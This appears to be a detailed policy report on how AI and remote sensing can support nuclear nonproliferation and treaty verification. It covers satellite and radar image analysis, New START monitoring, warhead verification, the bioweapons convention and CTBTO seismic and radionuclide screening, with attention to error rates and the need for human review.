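Air-defence missile sites are a useful comparison because there are more of them than nuclear sites. *SAMChat* (2025) describes a small model that works with both images and text. Its developers took coordinates from a list compiled by satellite-imagery enthusiasts, and a military imagery expert checked the pictures, which left 318 images of 129 sites. The developers added 100 civilian images to test whether the model mistook ordinary places for military ones.

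Even with a perfect score on those 100 images, the false alarm rate could be as high as 3%, by the 3/n rule used for the camera tests. In the million-tile search, that would be 30,000 false alarms. A test for wide-area search therefore needs a very large number of harmless images, which are easy to collect. They should include the places most likely to cause confusion. For silo domes, that means tennis courts and building sites as well as random stretches of desert.

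Synthetic images can supplement the few real images of nuclear sites, but they carry over assumptions about those sites. *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery* (2024) describes how software that generated pictures of nuclear power plants drew on a small stock of real ones, so its output leaned towards what people already expect a plant to look like. This is a serious weakness in a tool meant to find unfamiliar sites. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) reports a similar shortage of radar images. Labelling them requires expensive expertise, and models trained on a few examples tend to learn the noise in those examples.

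A nuclear site may also have no distinctive shape to search for. In 2024 Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, described the visible signs of weapons work as subtle, different from one facility to the next and often deliberately hidden, and reported that no automatic method could tell whether a site was making weapons. Image models have improved a great deal since then, but that doesn't help much when two buildings look alike from above and differ only in what happens inside. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) reports early promise from combining AI with thermal images, which record heat, but still describes detection without human analysts as difficult because states conceal their activities.

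The researchers tested all of these image models on places they had already identified. None of the experiments measured how many unknown nuclear sites a tool would find in a large region, or how many harmless places it would flag.

### Comparing radar images of one place

Analysts can watch one place repeatedly instead of searching everywhere once. Radar satellites are well suited to this because they send out their own pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes from many points along the satellite's path into one detailed image.

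Each pixel records the strength of the echo and its phase, meaning the point in the wave's cycle at which it came back. Coherent change detection compares two images that the satellite took from the same path on different dates. For each small patch of ground, software calculates the coherence:

γ = |Σ a·b*| / √(Σ|a|² · Σ|b|²)

Here a and b are the complex numbers that store strength and phase for matching pixels in the two images, b* is the complex conjugate of b, and the sums run over the pixels in the patch. If the ground hasn't moved, the phase differs by about the same amount in every pixel, the terms add up, and γ is close to 1. If a truck has churned up the gravel, the phase differences are random, the terms largely cancel, and γ falls towards 0.

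The method can reveal disturbances that an ordinary photograph doesn't show. In Korda's example, a photograph shows only a road leading into a facility, while the radar pair shows that something, perhaps construction or heavy vehicles, disturbed the road between the two dates. In 2018 CNS compared radar images of Iran's missile test site at Shahrud, taken about three weeks apart, and found signs of heavy vehicles. *Geo4Nonpro 2.0* (Hanham, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) reports that ordinary satellite pictures taken soon afterwards showed disrupted soil that suggested an engine test.

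This arithmetic doesn't require AI, but machine learning is useful afterwards for ranking hundreds of changes and setting aside the ordinary ones. Rain and moving vegetation also lower coherence, and a supply truck leaves much the same tracks as one carrying something secret. The examples from Iran and from Korda's article illustrate the method but don't measure its false alarm rate. To measure that, researchers would need image pairs of places where someone on the ground had recorded every disturbance.

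### Sorting text and trade records

Much of an analyst's context comes from text in more languages than any one analyst reads. Language models can translate an entire provincial newspaper overnight and pull out mentions of a company or place. The analyst should then read the few important items in the original, because a mistranslated place name can send the search to the wrong location.

Some groups also want software to estimate risk. *Development of a Visualization Platform for Assessing Nuclear Proliferation Risks* (Kwon, 2025) describes a system from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute. A web crawler, a program that collects pages automatically, gathers material on North Korea from sources such as the analysis site 38 North, the news site Daily NK and the Institute for Science and International Security. Language software and deep learning extract the relevant information. The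 platform then combines technical and political factors and displays the resulting risk level.

Experts chose the factors over several rounds of questioning and compared them in pairs to set their weights. A change in the displayed level may therefore reflect a real event, an extraction mistake or the experts' choice of weights, and users need to be able to tell which. The abstract reports no error rate or independent test. Testing the risk level itself would be hard because so few states have ever built nuclear weapons.

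Repeated reports of one observation can look like independent evidence, as reposted videos can. If 38 North publishes an analysis of a satellite image and two news sites report on it, a crawler collects three articles based on one observation. It would be better to group articles by the original image, document or witness they rely on, and language models can help with this.

Mistakes with trade records can do more harm to outsiders, because a wrong match can tie an innocent firm to a weapons programme. A model can match company names and read the free-text descriptions, but the same company may appear under several spellings and in several scripts, and customs categories often put specialised and ordinary goods together. None of the experiments described here tested AI on trade records. A group that wants to use AI on them could build its own test from past court cases that document illegal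 shipments, but the test would include only the kinds of shipment that investigators caught.

### Why a second source is worth more than a better score

Real sites are so rare that improving the model helps a wide-area search less than one might expect. The table compares three ways of improving the earlier million-tile search, in which the tool finds 95% of sites and wrongly flags 1% of other tiles.

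| Evidence for a given tile | Chance that it holds a real site |
|---|---|
| A flag from the original tool | About 1 in 1,050 |
| A flag from a tool that finds every site | About 1 in 1,000 |
| A flag from a tool with half the false alarms | About 1 in 530 |
| A flag from the original tool, and a second independent source that is just as accurate | About 1 in 12 |

The second source multiplies the odds that a flagged place is a nuclear site by 95, the ratio of its 95% detection rate to its 1% false alarm rate, just as the first flag did. Halving the false alarm rate only doubles those odds. Analysts also need the second source only for places the tool has already flagged, not for the whole region.

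Checking flags can be expensive. In 2018 BlackSky expected to sell images for $400 or less. At $400 each, a separate image for each of the original tool's roughly 10,000 flags would cost about $4 million. Analysts do better to start with free sources, such as older images, maps and company websites, and spend money only on the places they can't rule out that way.

As with the chemical detectors, corroboration depends on the sources being independent. Two models trained on the same pictures tend to make the same mistakes, and a second satellite photograph of a misleading roof is just as misleading. The best second source is a different kind of evidence, assessed without knowledge of the first.

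Kangson, near Pyongyang, shows how hard this can be to judge. In May 2018 the *Washington Post* reported that North Korea had a secret uranium enrichment site there, which a defector had described. In July CNS used public information and satellite images to find the likely building, and an intelligence source confirmed the information to a journalist at *The Diplomat*. The images showed a large guarded building but couldn't show what was inside. If the intelligence source relied on the same defector, the enrichment claim had only one source, although it appeared to have three.

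### Watching countries from outside

CNS used the Kangson images in Geo4Nonpro, a website it had launched in 2016 where selected experts marked what they saw in satellite pictures of suspected weapons sites. The organisers hoped the marks would eventually help train software. They invited 526 experts, but Hanham and colleagues judged the 237 who joined too few for machine learning.

The crowd was more useful for examining known sites than for finding new ones. At Shahrud, a newcomer quickly spotted a fresh scorch mark, helped by an image cropped to a small area. Users left more marks on missile test sites than on places without obvious features, and more on sites in the news than on others. At one Syrian site, a single user who claimed to be a high-school student contributed nearly 30 marks. Because attention was so uneven, an unmarked part of an image was weak evidence that nothing was there.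 Software has an advantage here because it examines every tile in the same way.

VERTIC, a London organisation that specialises in verification, led a more systematic assessment of North Korea's nuclear programme from 2019 to March 2026, with Canadian government funding. Its partners included CNS, the British defence think tank Royal United Services Institute, and the Vienna-based research group Open Nuclear Network. Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Completes Multi-year VERTIC-led Project on Open-Source Assessments* (2026) describes the work. VERTIC and CNS first modelled the country's nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to weapons material. Open Nuclear Network used the results to work out what kinds of arsenal North Korea could build. Later work extended the estimates to 2034.

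For a reactor at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex, the researchers combined a computer model of the reactor core with satellite monitoring. They needed both, because the model gives only the range of what the reactor could produce under different ways of running it, and the images help show which of these fits what is happening at the site. The researchers also revised their enrichment estimates after North Korean state media published photographs in 2024 and 2025, though they had to allow for what the government had chosen to show.

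In August 2026, Open Nuclear Network's staff saw technical organisations in Asia using the project's uranium estimates in their own presentations, according to the network's *ONN Expands Research Reach and Uptake at INMM 67th Annual Meeting*. This suggests that specialists find the estimates credible, but it doesn't confirm them. No inspectors have been in North Korea since 2009, so nobody can run the kind of check that the American declassification provided in 2010.

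### Training analysts

AI can shorten the search, but a person still has to judge what it finds. *Training the next generation of nuclear analysts*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), estimates that a newcomer can need years to become highly competent. Most analysts outside government teach themselves. In July 2025, FAS trained more than two dozen people at a week-long boot camp in Washington. A second, in Montreal in June 2026, drew over 250 applications from around the world.

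Participants learned to use mapping tools, 3D modelling, flight tracking and freedom of information requests. The first day included sessions on judging sources and on cognitive bias. Participants then worked together on real questions, such as whether the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine was operating. The trainers warned against putting speed before accuracy.

That warning matters more now that a beginner with an AI tool can produce a professional-looking annotated image in minutes. Korda fears that untrained analysts will add to disinformation, and lists fake and manipulated images among the new difficulties. It would be sensible for beginners to analyse images by hand first, which would also give the group results to compare with a tool's answers.

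### When suppliers withhold images

Open-source analysts depend on satellite companies that can stop selling them images. In March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Planet Labs, a Californian company with a large fleet of imaging satellites, delayed its images of the Middle East by 14 days. On 4 April it announced that it would withhold images of Iran and the conflict region indefinitely at the US government's request, as Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. In a message quoted by The Jerusalem Post, the company described the government's request to all suppliers as voluntary. Vantor, another large American supplier, had also restricted images of parts of the region, but told Gohd, in *'It probably will start a precedent'*, that no specific government request had prompted this.

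The companies have since eased some of the limits. The Russian-language article *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Кенер, 2026) reported in July that Planet had reopened access to about 250,000 images taken since 9 March. In October the image reseller Apollo Mapping told customers in *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that the closed zones, which had also covered some places in Europe and North America, had shrunk significantly. By late November Planet had restored only part of its Middle East coverage, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). The House Intelligence Committee has asked for a new plan for regulating satellite companies that work with the government. Such a plan could give officials more influence over what the companies sell.

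Supporters of the restrictions feared that Iran was using commercial satellite images to choose targets. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, doubts that the restrictions achieved much, because Chinese and other suppliers quickly offered images of the same places. But Chinese images are a poor substitute for some analysts, such as those studying China's silos, who could hardly treat them as independent.

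In May the *Washington Post* counted at least 228 damaged structures and items of equipment across 15 American military sites, starting from 128 satellite images that Iranian state-affiliated media had published. Because Iran had an obvious motive to exaggerate, the reporters checked 109 of the images against pictures from Sentinel-2, a European satellite programme whose images are free (Kelevitch, 2026, *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*). This reversed the usual order of tipping and cueing, since the sharp images came first and the coarse ones were used to check them.

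Coarse images can confirm that a large building has burned, but they can't replace sharp ones in every task. One Sentinel-2 pixel covers at best 10 by 10 metres, the same area as 400 pixels in a half-metre image, so a model trained on half-metre images needs retraining and a new test before it can be used on Sentinel-2 images.

Gaps in the supply of images can also go unnoticed in an automated search. If no new images of a region arrive, a tool that looks for changes raises no flags there, and its map of results will look the same as if nothing had changed. Analysts should therefore record which places the tool examined, on which dates and at what resolution, and mark the rest as unseen.

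## Checking treaty limits when inspections are rare or refused

Open-source analysts often study countries that would prefer not to be observed. Treaty partners can instead agree to show each other their weapons, as the United States and Russia did under New START, which expired on 5 February 2026.

### What the two countries lost

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia each to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), a joint report from Princeton University and the Federation of American Scientists, summarises the checks on these limits. Twice a year, each side told the other how many weapons it had, of which types and where. Each side also notified the other when a missile or launcher changed base or status.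 Inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year, ten of them to bases with deployed weapons. There they could pick a missile, have the host show them its front section under a cover, count the bumps made by the warheads, and compare the total with the declared number.

Most verification under New START had stopped well before the treaty expired. Inspections paused during the pandemic and never resumed. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) recounts that Russia suspended its participation in 2023, arguing that it couldn't separate arms control from the war in Ukraine. The United States then withheld its own data and notifications. The treaty's expiration in February 2026 also ended its limits and the two countries' promise not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that, for the first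 time since 1972, no treaty capped their strategic weapons.

No replacement for New START is in sight. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep the limits for another year, but President Donald Trump wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", according to CSIS's *A New Era*. Just after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Six months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) described the two countries as living without arms control, with no dialogue under way. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and China's president,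 Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### Showing weapons to satellites

Morić and Korda propose an interim arrangement for this situation, with no inspectors on site. It could be a treaty or a political understanding. Arms control has long relied on "national technical means", a state's own satellites and other intelligence, which the other side promises not to interfere with. Under what Morić and Korda call "cooperative technical means", the other side would also make itself easier to observe by satellite.

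The United States and Russia would begin by reaffirming the New START limits and resuming data exchanges and notifications. Analysts would then have declarations to check against satellite images, just as a reviewer of camera footage needs the operator's list of cask movements.

The next method is agreed satellite viewings. The inspecting side would choose a launcher and a period when its satellite will pass over, and the host would open the silo door or the submarine's missile hatch during that period. The agreement would limit how many viewings each side could request per year.

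AI would be used mostly at air bases. Radar satellites would watch the bases in all weather, and a model would detect the aircraft, sort them by type and count the nuclear bombers. When the sky cleared, the system would direct a sharper optical satellite to read a code painted on each bomber, and remote inspectors would check that the aircraft was at its declared base. This is tipping and cueing, except that the owner has labelled the target. Road-mobile missile launchers would carry codes or simpler markings at their base, but crews could cover or remove the simpler markings before going on patrol.

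The parties would ban undeclared heavy traffic at warhead storage sites. Software would compare radar images of the roads to find signs of disturbance, as analysts did at Iran's missile test site. One of the report's ideas is to lay metal chains across the access roads. Wind can't move them, but a truck would shift them enough for a radar satellite to detect.

Countries have relied on satellites to check treaty limits before. The United States never ratified SALT II, a 1979 treaty with the Soviet Union, but both countries observed it until 1986 without on-site inspections. In January 2025, the US State Department's arms control bureau reported "with high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the New START limits, although Russia had withheld its data for almost two years. This is good evidence that a large build-up would be noticed, but weaker evidence that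 a small one would be. However, the bureau could also draw on secret intelligence and on what American inspectors had learned in earlier years.

There is less evidence for the AI component. Morić and Korda present radar images of a Russian air base in which an algorithm has detected and classified the aircraft. These show that the method is feasible, but there are too few images to estimate how often it would be wrong over a year of daily counts.

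### What the images can't confirm

A host country could help the other side count warheads by removing the cover from a missile's nose to expose its re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere. Observers could count the cones but couldn't tell whether each one held a nuclear warhead or was a decoy.

Morić and Korda accept this because the count still gives an upper limit. A state gains little by passing off an empty cone as a warhead, since the cone would use up part of the state's own allowance. Under New START, a host could declare an object non-nuclear and inspectors could check the claim with a radiation detector. Without inspectors, a host with decoys on its missiles would have to let them count as warheads. The parties could also assign a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, much as New START counted every bomber as carrying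 one. Then nobody would need to see the warheads, but the official total could be far from the real one.

They also argue that on-site inspections rarely uncovered violations directly, and that a refusal to cooperate or explain is a better sign of cheating. Because remote viewings disturb a base less than visitors do, the parties could agree to more of them.

Making more checks can compensate for each one being much less reliable. Suppose a state has 400 missiles and 20 of them carry more warheads than declared. Ten perfect inspections of randomly chosen missiles would find at least one of the 20 about 40% of the time. Forty remote observations of randomly chosen missiles would find at least one about 64% of the time, even if each had only a 50% chance of revealing extra warheads on a missile that carried them. This holds only if the observations fail independently, as they might if passing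 clouds caused the failures.

Morić and Korda want governments to be able to use commercial satellite images because a government could publish them as proof of a violation without revealing what its own satellites can do. But they write that it isn't known whether these images can reliably show if an open silo contains a missile, though they think the best government satellites probably could. If only secret images can settle a dispute, other countries have to take the accuser's word. The supply of commercial images can also stop, as it did for the Middle East in March, and Washington has more influence over the large American suppliers than Moscow or Beijing does.

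### Whose model does the counting

Treaty partners would also have to decide whose software analyses the images. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that past verification rested on physical measurements that trained experts could validate for themselves. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, for example, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz are mainly concerned with limits on military AI, and they argue that AI systems have no comparable test. The same problem arises here, because neither government can look inside the other's model and confirm that it counts fairly.

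Each side could build its own model instead. The two models would then sometimes give different results, and the differences might not be random. Researcher Sara Al-Sayed studies how bias in training data could distort the interpretation of images of strategic weapons (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Sara Al-Sayed*). An American model's training data might well include far more good pictures of American bombers than of Russian ones, and a Russian model's the reverse.

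Even a good model would make mistakes often enough to matter. Suppose a base has 15 declared nuclear bombers and 25 other large aircraft. If a model mistakes 2% of the other aircraft for nuclear bombers, and the mistakes are independent, it will misidentify at least one of them in about 40% of the images. Repeating the count the next day may not help, because the model can misidentify the same aircraft again if it is parked at the same angle.

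A mistaken count would be a nuisance between friendly governments, but it could do more harm between the United States and Russia. Trump had already accused Russia of "grossly" violating New START, and a government that expects cheating is likely to read an error as confirmation. Morić and Korda therefore want a body like New START's consultative commission, where the parties can raise technical questions and settle disputes in private. If both sides still attend, they can discuss a mistaken count there instead of at a press conference.

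If both governments built a model together, they could agree on the training images, test it on their own bases and freeze the version, but each would also learn exactly which mistakes it makes, and neither would want to depend on it alone. It seems better to let each side sort images with whatever model it likes, and to agree that a model's count is never evidence of a violation. The evidence would be the image and the code on the aircraft, which people on both sides can read. This is somewhat slower, but speed matters little for a limit of 700 missiles and bombers, where a militarily important change would take months.

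None of this helps if a government doesn't want its weapons seen. Russia's objection to inspections was partly about access. When Putin suspended participation in 2023, he complained that the Americans kept trying to get to Russian nuclear facilities. Remote viewing would keep inspectors out and let the host decide what to uncover, but it would still expose weapons to the satellites of a country that Russia regards as hostile. China has refused even talks on reducing nuclear risks, although Morić and Korda expect it to become more open to them as it grows more confident that its forces could survive an attack. The proposal makes an agreement easier to reach but doesn't make governments want one, and the Shenzhen summit is weak evidence that they do.

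A government could also act alone, showing others what it is doing without waiting for a formal agreement. Patton and Podvig (2025) explore this approach, called "demonstrative verification", in *Verification Without a Treaty*, a study from the UN's disarmament research institute.

### Recognising a warhead without learning its design

Past treaties mostly limited missiles, bombers and launchers, and didn't cap stored warheads or short-range weapons. Morić and Korda cite estimates that Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 short-range weapons and the United States has about 200. Satellites alone couldn't verify a treaty that limited all warheads. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) notes that they can detect movement but can't tell nuclear from conventional items.

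If inspectors return, they may start at sites where there is nothing secret to see. Morić and Korda suggest visits to storage sites that a state has declared free of nuclear weapons, after which satellites could check that nothing changes. *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig, 2023) describes an earlier field test of this kind of inspection by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research.

Dismantling is harder to verify. Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026) describe the problem in *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*. Inspectors have to be sure that the object a state takes apart is a real warhead, not a mock-up standing in for one hidden elsewhere, without learning which materials the warhead contains or how much of them. The host regards this information as a military secret, and many experts argue that the Non-Proliferation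 Treaty forbids sharing it.

The usual way to check a secret object without revealing its design is an information barrier, equipment that measures the object and shows the inspector only a yes or no. Some designs check for agreed attributes, such as the presence of a particular material. Others compare the object with a template, a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Template comparison reveals less about the design than attribute checks do, but a fake reference would let matching fakes pass. Inspectors could reduce this risk by choosing the reference themselves from missiles on duty.

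The host worries that the box stores or leaks the measurement, and the inspector worries that it shows "yes" to anything. Each would like to examine the electronics closely, but neither wants to leave the other alone with them. So some researchers have tried to protect the secret by physical means, so that the recorded data never contain the design.

The system that Fichtlscherer and colleagues analyse, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is of this kind. X-rays pass through the object, and a single-pixel detector measures how much radiation gets through, giving one number rather than an image. Inspectors compare the numbers for the template and the object. The paper also presents a method for reconstructing an object from a finite number of readings, which the researchers implemented for simple symmetrical shapes. A single reading reveals little, but many together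 may reveal a lot, so an agreement would need to limit how many readings inspectors take.

Other work combines cryptography with measurement or record-keeping. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) covers measurement, using neutrons instead of X-rays. The 2025 paper on data exchange covers records. In general, a state can give its partner a digital fingerprint of each warhead's record without revealing the record, then reveal a few records that the partner selects. If a record matches its fingerprint, the state hasn't changed it since sharing the fingerprint. The record could still have been false from the start, so inspectors would have to compare some records with actual warheads.

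AI would be used here if a learned model made the yes-or-no decision. Training it on simulated warheads would keep secret measurements out of the model, which matters because a trained model can retain traces of its data. But, like the IAEA's map reader, it would still need a test on real examples, and only a nuclear-armed state can test it on real warheads. A rival government would then have to accept a result it couldn't reproduce, from a model whose workings it couldn't follow. Checking whether two numbers match within an agreed tolerance is much easier to defend to a suspicious parliament. A learned test would need to be considerably better than a physical one to make up for this, and no comparison on real warheads has been published.

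Whatever makes the decision, the parties have to agree in advance what a rejection means. If a device wrongly rejects one real warhead in 100 and a state dismantles 500, about five real warheads will fail. Retesting rejected warheads would reduce the chance of any wrong rejection to about 1 in 20, if the errors are independent. But it would also give fakes a second chance to pass, so a device that accepts 5% of fakes on one test would accept nearly 10%.

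### An AI system for the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons, and nearly every state has joined. The treaty has no inspectorate, and states' reports on their activities are voluntary in practice. In 2001 the United States rejected a verification agreement that governments had negotiated for years, and governments have made little progress on verification since.

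In a surprise announcement to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, Trump said his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that ...". NewsNation's *Trump announces AI project to enforce bioweapons rules* (2025) reports that he also said he would meet international leaders about the project. Russia called the idea "brilliant".

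The announcement didn't explain what the system would examine. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), published on The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, notes that Trump spent less than two minutes on the subject and offered little substance. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reported no further action as of early December 2025.

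Bans on biological weapons are hard to verify because the same equipment and methods can make medicines or weapons. Some specialists think that true verification may be impossible for this reason. Fluegel, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that experts disagree about how useful AI would be, but that none expects it to solve the problem alone.

When a model flags a camera image in nuclear safeguards, an inspector can check the operator's records, ask questions and visit the plant, but nobody would be entitled to follow up if a model flagged a biology laboratory. Even where a right to inspect exists, it may go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that none has ever taken place.

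A tool that scanned public sources for hints of secret programmes, one of the uses Fluegel mentions, would also pick up propaganda. Russia has spent years spreading false claims about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine, and software that treated the number of reports as a sign of risk would rank those laboratories near the top. If one government built the system, others would have to decide whether to trust its results, as they do with a rival's bomber count, but without agreed limits or images to check them against.

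Fluegel advises treating the speech as a political opening and worrying less about its technical content. American AI tools could help poorer countries with biomedical research and with the reports that states already exchange to build confidence. This is a modest use, but a language model can reasonably translate the reports and compare one year's with the next, and a mistake in a voluntary report is unlikely to start a crisis. The work would also produce a set of consistent records, which the convention lacks and a future inspectorate could use. The plan's weakness is that it depends on lasting interest from Washington, and Fluegel was already warning ten weeks after the speech that the commitment might lapse.

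## Monitoring the ban on nuclear tests

The ban on nuclear tests has a worldwide monitoring network, even though its treaty still needs nine more ratifications to take effect. The CTBTO (2026) reports that 307 of the 337 planned facilities are certified. Most of the events the network records are earthquakes, so staff have to search a large amount of ordinary data for signs of a nuclear test, which is very rare.

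### How signals become a bulletin

At the CTBTO's data centre in Vienna, software first examines each station's data separately. It picks out signals that rise above the background noise and records features such as their time, strength and direction.

The software must then work out which signals at different stations came from the same event, which seismologists call association. Waves from an earthquake at a given place and time should reach each station at a predictable moment, so the software looks for a place and time that would explain several signals. This is difficult because the network records more than a hundred real events a day, and many signals belong to none of them.

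The software produces a first list of events within an hour, a second within four hours and a third within six, adding data that arrive late. Analysts then check every event on the third list. They delete events that never happened, correct locations, separate events that the software has merged, and look for any it missed. Member states receive the result as a reviewed bulletin.

Since January 2018 analysts have also used a program called NET-VISA, which starts from a model of how often events happen, how waves travel and how reliably each station detects them. It searches for the set of events that best explains both the signals that stations recorded and the lack of signals at other stations. A model trained only on past earthquakes would give quiet regions little or no chance of an event and might reject a signal from one. NET-VISA's designers therefore gave every place on Earth some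 chance of an event.

In the 1,200 days after analysts began using NET-VISA to look for missed events, their bulletin listed 4.6% more events than before, about seven more a day. The older software's list didn't grow over the same years, so an increase in earthquakes probably doesn't explain the difference. Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues (2025) report in *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* that by September 2025 the CTBTO was adding NET-VISA's events to its automatic lists. They were also preparing to train it on five to ten years of data, and had developed a way to measure how closely an automatic bulletin matches one made by people.

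### Removing events that never happened

Analysts reject more than half of the events on the first automatic list. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model could remove these false events earlier. The researchers used 587,407 events that the CTBTO's software had listed between October 2013 and November 2023, and counted an event as real if it matched one in the analysts' own bulletin. They trained their models on the earlier years and tested them on the last year.

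The method copies a question that analysts ask, which is whether a station that stayed silent ought to have recorded the event. For a proposed event of a given size and place, the researchers estimate the probability p that each station would detect it. If stations behave independently, the probability of the observed pattern is

∏ p (over the stations that detected it) × ∏ (1 − p) (over those that didn't)

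Suppose four nearby stations each had a 90% chance of recording an event, and none did. If the event were real, the chance of all four missing it would be 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, so the software has probably combined unrelated signals. The model also checks whether the signals arrived at the expected time and with the expected strength.

The researchers set each model to keep 95% of the real events and counted how many false ones it rejected:

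| Information the model used | False events rejected |
|---|---|
| Depth, magnitude and number of stations | 30% |
| The same, plus the fit of arrival times and signal strengths | 35% |
| The same, plus which stations did and didn't detect the event | 59% |
| Raw pattern of detections, in a more complex model | 64% |
| Everything above, in the more complex model | 72% |

Most of the improvement came from the silent stations. An analyst can also use the simpler models to see which part of the evidence doesn't fit, while the complex model's reasoning is hard to follow.

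The test year contained about 169 listed events a day. If the share of real ones was the same as in the whole dataset, about 70 were real and 99 false. The best simple model would remove about 58 of the false ones and the best complex model about 71, but each would also discard three or four real events a day. A treaty monitor can't accept that loss, especially if the discarded events tend to be the weakest. It would be safer to use the model to move doubtful events to the end of the queue, with its reasons attached, and let analysts decide which to discard. An explanation that analysts can check is then probably more useful than catching another dozen false events a day.

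Analysts may also save less time than the table suggests. The researchers tested their models on the first automatic list, but analysts work from the third, which draws on more data. The answer key also contains the analysts' mistakes, as can happen with camera footage.

### Earthquake or explosion

Once analysts have established that an event was real, they need to work out what caused it. An event tens of kilometres down is almost certainly natural. Analysts can also compare the seismic waves. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, while an earthquake happens when rock slides along a fault, so the two produce different proportions of each type of wave. The CTBTO screens out events that look natural, and member states judge the rest.

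The announcement of the *HPC Workshop for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* lists this kind of classification as a possible use of AI. At a CTBTO conference in September 2025, the panel *Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and High-Performance Computing* was still discussing how to build such methods into the organisation's software.

Developers have very few examples of nuclear tests, the events they most want a classifier to recognise. The network has detected all six tests that North Korea has declared. A classifier that recognised all six could still miss up to 39% of similar tests, by the same calculation as in the camera example. Recordings from before the network existed help, but they come from different stations and mostly from much larger explosions.

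Governments can produce more training examples by setting off conventional explosives underground. On 30 September 2026 the United States carried out an experiment of this kind to improve its ability to detect small nuclear explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). Researchers know the exact cause, time and size of such explosions. But a classifier trained on them learns to recognise explosions in general, because seismic waves don't show whether an explosion was nuclear.

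### Screening radioactivity readings

Radioactive particles or gases can provide that missing evidence. Each radioactive isotope gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a detector's spectrum has peaks that show which isotopes are present. Software suggests a list of isotopes, and a specialist corrects it.

Emmons, Truax and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Peak-Based Nuclide Identification in HPGe γ-Spectrometry with Machine Learning and SHAP*, trained models to identify isotopes using about 1,600 spectra from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Expert analysts had already fitted the peaks and determined which of 65 isotopes were present. The best model scored 0.97 on a measure that combines the share of isotopes found with the share of identifications that were correct, while standard commercial software scored 0.84. Both found about 96% of the isotopes, but a quarter of the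 software's identifications were wrong, compared with about 2% of the model's.

A further test on 123 more recent spectra gave a less favourable result. The model still scored higher overall than the commercial software, at 0.92 against 0.80, but it found only 92% of the isotopes, while the software found 97%. Some of its misses came from samples that combined an isotope of cadmium with much stronger isotopes of silver, a combination found in fewer than ten training samples. Because an unusual combination may be what matters in treaty monitoring, it would be sensible to keep the commercial software's longer list and use the model to rank the isotopes on it.

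The study used laboratory samples from nuclear forensics research, and people had fitted the peaks before the model analyzed them. It therefore doesn't show how well the model would do on air filters from the CTBTO's stations, or how much of the specialists' time the model would save.

In *Geolocating Particulate Filters from the IMS Based on Machine Learning*, Milbrath, Hagen and Svinth (2025) trained a model on more than 200,000 spectra from the International Monitoring System (IMS) to tell which station each one came from. It was right about 95% of the time, averaged across stations. If a spectrum doesn't look like its station's usual readings, either something unusual is in the air or the data are faulty. The model partly recognises stations by the electrical behaviour of their detectors, so replacing a detector could also trigger an alarm. The tool is therefore better suited to finding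 equipment problems than nuclear tests.

Radioactive xenon is harder to interpret because reactors and plants that make medical isotopes release it too. Liljegren, Ringbom and Jansson (2025), in *Radioxenon sample association using a machine learning approach*, trained a model on about 10,000 simulations to group samples from the same source based on their timing, their strength and the path of the wind. They then applied it to two years of Swedish measurements. The model sorted the samples quickly, but the paper's summary gives no error rate, which would be hard to calculate because the true source of some real samples is unknown.

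### The dispute over 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of secret nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020. The same day the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said that its network had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test explosion at the time of the alleged 2020 test, and that later, more detailed analysis had not changed that finding.

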